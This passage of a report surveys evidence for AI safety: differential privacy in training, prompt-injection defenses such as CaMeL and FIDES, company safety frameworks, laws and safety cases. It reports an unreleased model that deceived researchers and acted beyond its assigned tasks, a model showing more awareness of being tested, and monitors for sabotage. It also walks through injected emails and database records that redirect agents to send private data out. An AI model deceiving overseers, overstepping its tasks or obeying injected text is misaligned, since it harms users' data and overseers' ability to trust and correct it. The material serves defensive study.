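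The smaller ε is, the less including a record can affect the output, and at ε = 0 it has almost no effect. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including a record can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. An attacker who starts with even odds that a particular record was in the data can then reach odds of at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

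The definition also limits membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of the examples that were not in the data can correctly flag at most about 0.74% of those that were. This limit holds for every attack, including ones not yet invented. But it grows exponentially with ε, and at ε = 7 the same calculation gives 110%, which does not restrict the attacker at all.

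The usual training method, called DP-SGD, changes each update of the model's weights:

1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute the gradient for each one separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping limits how far any example can move the sum of the gradients. If the clipping threshold C is 1, an example whose gradient has length 40 affects the sum no more than one whose gradient has length 1. The noise hides a movement of length C, and a separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all the updates.

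This drawback arises because clipping and noise hide facts that appear in only one document, so the model learns mainly what many examples have in common. The amount of noise doesn't depend on batch size, so developers can reduce its relative effect by using larger batches, but these take more computation.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and loss of quality

Google used this method to train a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. Google kept the sequences short to limit the computation that such large batches require.

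The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give an average factuality score for text about each subject.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
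| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factuality, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Factuality, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The largest loss is on TriviaQA, where many answers probably depend on facts that few documents contain. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

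VaultGemma's developers also tested it for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. If the samples were independent, the zero-failure formula would bound the rate of this kind of copying at about three samples in a million. The differential privacy guarantee is broader because it also covers other ways of extracting the data.

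However, the guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or people. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. ε is multiplied by the number of records in a group, so for seven copies it rises from 2 to 14. e^ε then rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, which is too large to be useful. In addition to the guarantee, Google kept its usual heuristic filters for removing some personal information from the data.

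Google released VaultGemma mainly to encourage research, but it also uses differential privacy in a smaller system that people use, the next-word predictor in its phone keyboard, Gboard. In 2023, Google researchers reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and that future launches of its neural language models would require them. Predicting the next word on a keyboard is a much narrower task than a general-purpose model's, and the developers reduced the loss of quality from differential privacy by first training the models on public data.

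### Heuristic privacy defenses against a nearly vacuous bound

Because strong guarantees reduce accuracy so much, researchers have proposed heuristic privacy defenses. They usually argue that these defenses preserve accuracy and still stop realistic attacks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five such defenses on CIFAR-10 and found that the original evaluations had greatly underestimated the privacy leaks.

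One reason was that the standard test averages over the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 ordinary models to measure how exposed each image was. With false positives limited to 0.1%, an attacker could identify the most exposed image 99.9% of the time it was in the training data, but the average success rate across the dataset was only 4%. They point out that a "defense" could publish whether one particular person's data was used and still pass the standard test if the dataset was large enough.

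They therefore planted 500 "canaries" in the data, examples chosen to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models for each defense, including each canary in half of them. Mislabeled images worked well as canaries for most defenses. They also adapted the attacks. For example, the HAMP defense scrambles the model's confidence scores, so they used only the predicted labels. This raised the attack's success almost threefold, even before they added canaries.

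Another defense, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them, using for each example only the models that had not seen it. Its inventors proved that the first stage leaks nothing about an example if someone queries it on that example alone. The proof is correct but does not cover the complete system, because the final model also learns from similar examples. When a mislabeled image had a near-duplicate in the data, the attack identified it 52.7% of the time, compared with 13.8% without duplicates.

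For comparison, Aerni and colleagues ran DP-SGD with very little noise, tuned for accuracy. One version was at least 88% accurate with ε above 3,000, and the other was 91% accurate with ε above 100 million. Both guarantees were practically worthless, since a bound can be useless even at ε = 7. Yet both versions leaked much less than the five heuristic defenses. HAMP, the most private of the five, leaked ten times as much as the first version and was slightly less accurate. Defenses about as accurate as the second version leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did.

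This result suggests that methods designed to make a proof possible can be good heuristics even when their settings are too loose for a useful guarantee. To satisfy the definition of differential privacy, DP-SGD must limit the influence of every example, including unusual ones that a designer might overlook. With less noise, the formal bound weakens very quickly, but clipping still prevents any single example from dominating an update. Designers of the other defenses targeted particular signs of memorization, such as overconfident predictions, and attackers found others.

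The same approach has worked against jailbreaks. The faster version of erase-and-check has no guarantee but still caught most attacked prompts. But for image classifiers, adversarial training did better under attack than training designed to produce certificates. A method's connection to a proof is therefore a good reason to test it, but does not show that it will outperform other methods.

The evidence for loosely tuned DP-SGD also has limits. Aerni and colleagues used one dataset, and they knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beat the standard one unless the attacker could see the intermediate updates. A better attack might reveal larger leaks, and with ε above 3,000 no theorem rules that out. Two of the heuristic defenses reached slightly higher accuracy, 92–93%, but leaked far more. When the researchers pushed DP-SGD to about 92%, it no longer gave reasonable privacy either. A company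 that uses such settings should describe its protection as tested rather than guaranteed.

### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. Prompt injection is an attack that gets the model to follow instructions its user did not intend. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails about a project. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

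The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the emails as one stretch of text. Developers can filter suspicious text, add warnings to the prompt or train the model to distrust instructions in certain places. These defenses are heuristic because they depend on a model recognizing the attack. Developers can also ask a person to approve every important action, but people who see many such requests stop reading them carefully.

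The alternative is to accept that the model may be fooled and limit what can happen next. The programmer Simon Willison proposed using a privileged model that plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. An injected instruction may then corrupt a summary, but the quarantined model cannot send an email.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

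CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, turns this idea into a working agent. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps every value it retrieves hidden from the privileged model. If a step requires understanding text, the program passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer.

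The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this information against a policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending anything derived from a private file to someone not allowed to read it. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense.

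The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, though it can still affect the content of a step. If the plan is to look up a colleague's address in some notes and send a document there, an attacker who can edit the notes can change the address, and only a suitable policy would stop the email. Untrusted text can also determine which branch of the program runs, and it can make a summary false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's flexibility makes plans hard to analyze in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

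CaMeL's guarantee also fails to carry over when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but a database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, and the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction and added the email to its plan.

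Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If agents can pass on what their tools return, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will allow that data to shape another agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into trusted instructions and a separate set of values that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. The interpreter enforces the division. They tested 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo:

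| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so the benchmark cannot show any benefit from the guarantee for that model. But the benchmark does not include attacks adapted to the models, and the case for CaMeL depends on those. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale red-teaming in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

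Putting CaMeL in each agent substantially reduced task completion, though less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and another 0.85 points for the strongest two. Developers must also document the format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write code that processes those outputs without having access to them.

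### FIDES: tracking labels during the task

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, the agent chooses each step as it goes and doesn't need a complete plan in advance. The system labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Anything derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the labels against a policy, for example that untrusted data must not influence a payment.

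Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the confidentiality labels with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both may therefore go only to Alex, so the system stops the agent from sending it to Marco. The same rule prevents this leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

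If the agent read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterward would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name. A quarantined model can answer questions about the contents, and its answers can be limited to a fixed set, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the agent to act on a yes-or-no answer because one bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, though an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

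Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages are the tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
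| Successful injections in a separate test | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The FIDES paper highlights that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks. But it completed 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent, which is a large loss for most products. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss. It raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and with the policy checks turned off, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent.

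Better models can't recover all the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks on purpose, because it can't tell a bill the user wants paid from one an attacker has planted. In the banking and Slack environments, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to decide what to do based on what it reads.

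The zero successful injections depend on the policies and labels. Without policy checks, FIDES allowed 21 injections, while the best heuristic defense in the comparison allowed 20. Costa and colleagues labeled as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack targeted. In a real deployment, developers would have to label the data without knowing where attacks will come from, and the guarantee would not cover a source that they wrongly marked as trusted. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that changed the agent's text without causing a forbidden action, so a user could still receive a false summary.

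### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for the coding assistant Copilot CLI. That version is off by default and does not yet cover all tools. The server that connects agents to GitHub can now attach labels to the data it returns.

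By default, Agent Framework currently treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label loses the protection without warning. GitHub's server currently labels everything in a private repository as trusted by default, although a colleague's account could be compromised or someone could paste in outside text. Once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text, so the system can block harmless actions.

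Developers can also configure the toolkit to ask the user for approval instead of blocking a forbidden action. This recovers some of the lost tasks, but once the user approves an action, the guarantee no longer holds and protection depends on the user's judgment. The user should still see fewer requests than in a system that asks about every action, and each request can show which data caused the problem.

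Microsoft says that most agents in production still rely on a warning in the system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. AI companies also use automated attackers such as GPT-Red to train models to resist injected instructions. These defenses still let the agent act on what it reads, which is often what users want. Restricted designs make more sense where the actions are dangerous and the steps are predictable, as with an assistant that sorts public bug reports but never needs them to decide which files to change.

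## What developers and regulators accept as evidence

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. None of the frameworks requires a proven bound, or even a confidence limit on a failure rate, before release. The companies decide whether to release a model based on tests and expert judgment.

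### Release criteria in the safety frameworks

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers several dangers, including models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that any developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting. It commits more firmly to keeping its jailbreak filters at least as robust as an earlier product, its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

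Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The company dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Neither the 2025 version nor the 2026 version defines acceptable risk numerically.

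The current policy sets numerical thresholds for capability. One is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. This estimate does not settle the dispute, because the policy distinguishes faster research from faster progress. The policy also sets no confidence level for the comparison, so Anthropic must use its judgment when an estimate falls close to the threshold.

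The biological tests of Mythos 5.2 also produced numbers with no set cutoff. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. He calls such judgments "a function of vibes", but accepts that they usually lead to good decisions.

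Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a dangerous capability level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the considerations, including how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available and how often people have misused similar models. The company also considers whether a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add little risk. A rival's release could therefore make the risk acceptable without any change to Google DeepMind's model or safeguards.

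Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". Its 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro called the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological and similar weapons highly uncertain because there is little historical or experimental data. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest changes but criticized the company's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

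On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Four weeks later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use and planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to selected testers at first.

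OpenAI took precautions as soon as it could not rule out dangerous capabilities, but it did not hold its safeguards to the same standard. No company can rule out that someone will get around its filters, so that standard would have blocked the release.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. The decision had a commercial cost, because OpenAI had expected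 the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Tests are well suited to deciding against releasing a model, because a developer does not need to know the exact rate of deception to decide that it is too high. Releasing a model that has passed is harder to justify, because passing proves little.

The tests themselves also change. The system card for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's public report on the model's safety testing. On September 22, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI noted in the card's change log that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Rerunning the old model keeps comparisons with later ones fair, but OpenAI can revise the tests that make up "the bar" at any time.

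### What the laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI sets a maximum failure rate or requires a proof.

| Rule | Main duties | Safety figures required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy levels, stated by the provider |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Set criteria for acceptable risk, test the model and justify its release | Risk estimates, in words or numbers |
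| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | None |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing certified robustness. It applies to high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, credit and medical devices, and requires providers to address attacks including adversarial examples and data poisoning (the corruption of training data) where appropriate. A provider could offer either certificates or adversarial training and test results as evidence. Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate", but they were so late that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, which had been due to apply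 from August 2026.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, but may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a range of percentages. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but can choose its size.

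California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an event. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model posing "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban and follows California's approach. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

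GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The state laws therefore largely hold a company to a standard it wrote itself. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to dispute a finding that the remaining risk was "acceptable". Civil aviation's numerical failure target is a more definite standard for auditors to check against.

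### What security practitioners use

Surveys of companies that use machine learning help explain why regulators have felt little pressure to ask for proofs. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They worried most about data poisoning, which certificates of robustness to altered images do not address.

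Two years later, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, argued that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers should measure the attacker's costs as well as the success rate. The phishing-detector case that NIST recounts comes from this paper.

A larger survey by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), compared the six most studied attacks with the way 271 practitioners used AI. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would seldom have. A worst-case certificate protects against an attacker who knows everything about the model. If most attackers know much less, a company that uses one still loses accuracy in exchange for protection it rarely needs.

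These surveys mainly covered older kinds of systems, and language models have since made attacks easier. Anyone can type a jailbreak into a chatbot or hide an instruction in an email, yet the usual defenses are still heuristic.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers think this standard of evidence is far too low for very capable AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers provide three components:

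- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either always or with a stated probability.

Suppose an AI proposes settings for an electricity grid. The world model contains the equations for power flow and the range of possible demand, and the specification requires that no line carry more than its rated load. A separate program puts the settings into effect only if they come with a valid proof that they meet the specification. Because the proof is about the settings, nobody has to verify the huge neural network that proposed them. This avoids the computational problem that limits certified image classifiers to small networks or small perturbations.

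Finding proofs has become much easier since 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. But the theorem came with a precise statement of what to prove, which safety in the outside world lacks. Critics have always regarded the world model and the specification as the hard part.

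Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to the world only as far as its symbols describe the world correctly. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about current conditions. Writing the specification is no easier, because "do not help anyone cause serious harm" has no mathematical definition.

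Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the world model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

If a proof limits the risk of failure under the world model to one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, they can claim only that the total risk is at most about 1%. Lowering the proven limit to one in a billion would barely change that total, because nearly all of it comes from the engineers' judgment about the model.

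Proponents reply that a world model does not have to be exact. Nora Ammann, who has worked on the UK program described below, answered a range of objections in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The model can be cautious, allowing for every demand level or equipment failure that engineers consider possible, as long as what actually happens is among the cases it allows. AI can help write the models and specifications for people to review. The system can also compare its predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when the two differ.

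This is a good answer for power grids and for aircraft advisories like the ones Reluplex checked, where engineers already have equations and a short list of things that must not happen. It is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because a cautious model of what readers might do with its output would have to allow for harm from almost any response, and the verifier would approve almost nothing.

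The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop the idea in a program called Safeguarded AI, originally directed by David Dalrymple. It planned to fund mathematical languages and proof tools, a specialist team to train AI to use them, and trials in fields such as energy. In late 2025, ARIA dropped the specialist team and put more effort into the tools because it judged that general-purpose models were improving quickly enough to use them. The change fits recent progress in automated proof, but the program still has to work out how to describe the world and the rules mathematically, which is the problem the critics identified.

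### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with whatever evidence is available. One claim might rest on a proof, another on a failure rate measured in tests, and another on an engineer's opinion. A bound can therefore be useful even if it covers only part of the system.

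Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. In October 2025, Anthropic published a document close to a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rate the risk that a misaligned model would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes such an assessment every three to six months.

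Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, all stated in words. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of its behavior. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", and two arguments about how training works each make it "somewhat unlikely".

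Whether four modest reasons add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose an observer starts with even odds, the two stronger reasons each divide the odds by four, and the two weaker ones each divide them by two. If the four are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 64, to a probability of about 1.5%. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that models do not behave better when they suspect a test, the odds might fall only by a factor of four, to a probability of 20%.

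Anthropic's audit results cast doubt on that assumption. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored as aware of being tested in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The score is supposed to count only cases in which the awareness influenced something the model did. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether that influence made the model look safer, or by how much. The 43% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a judge model's reading of the model's internal states.

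Statistical bounds could strengthen some branches of such an argument. Suppose a developer monitors its internal models for sabotage and plants 299 disguised attempts to test the monitor. If the monitor catches them all, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its miss rate is 1%, at 95% confidence. If experts believe a model would make at most ten real attempts a year, the developer can expect at most 0.1 undetected attempts a year. Critics can at least see which number to challenge, because the 1% comes from the bound, while the ten and the belief that real attempts would resemble the planted ones come from judgment.

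Verbal grades are harder to challenge or combine than numbers. In its July 2026 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued partly that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying tendencies. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its general rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. The rating behind the comparison had changed, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

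Anthropic also corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February assessment had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate the model's answers, where the filters were off. Anthropic added that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. A safety case can include the claim that the filters are always on, but someone has to check that claim.

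The usual criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those responsible assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. Independent review is the standard remedy, but it is still limited for AI. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its automated-research threshold and leaves out important information.

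METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could not test the models or the monitoring themselves. They expect different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators.
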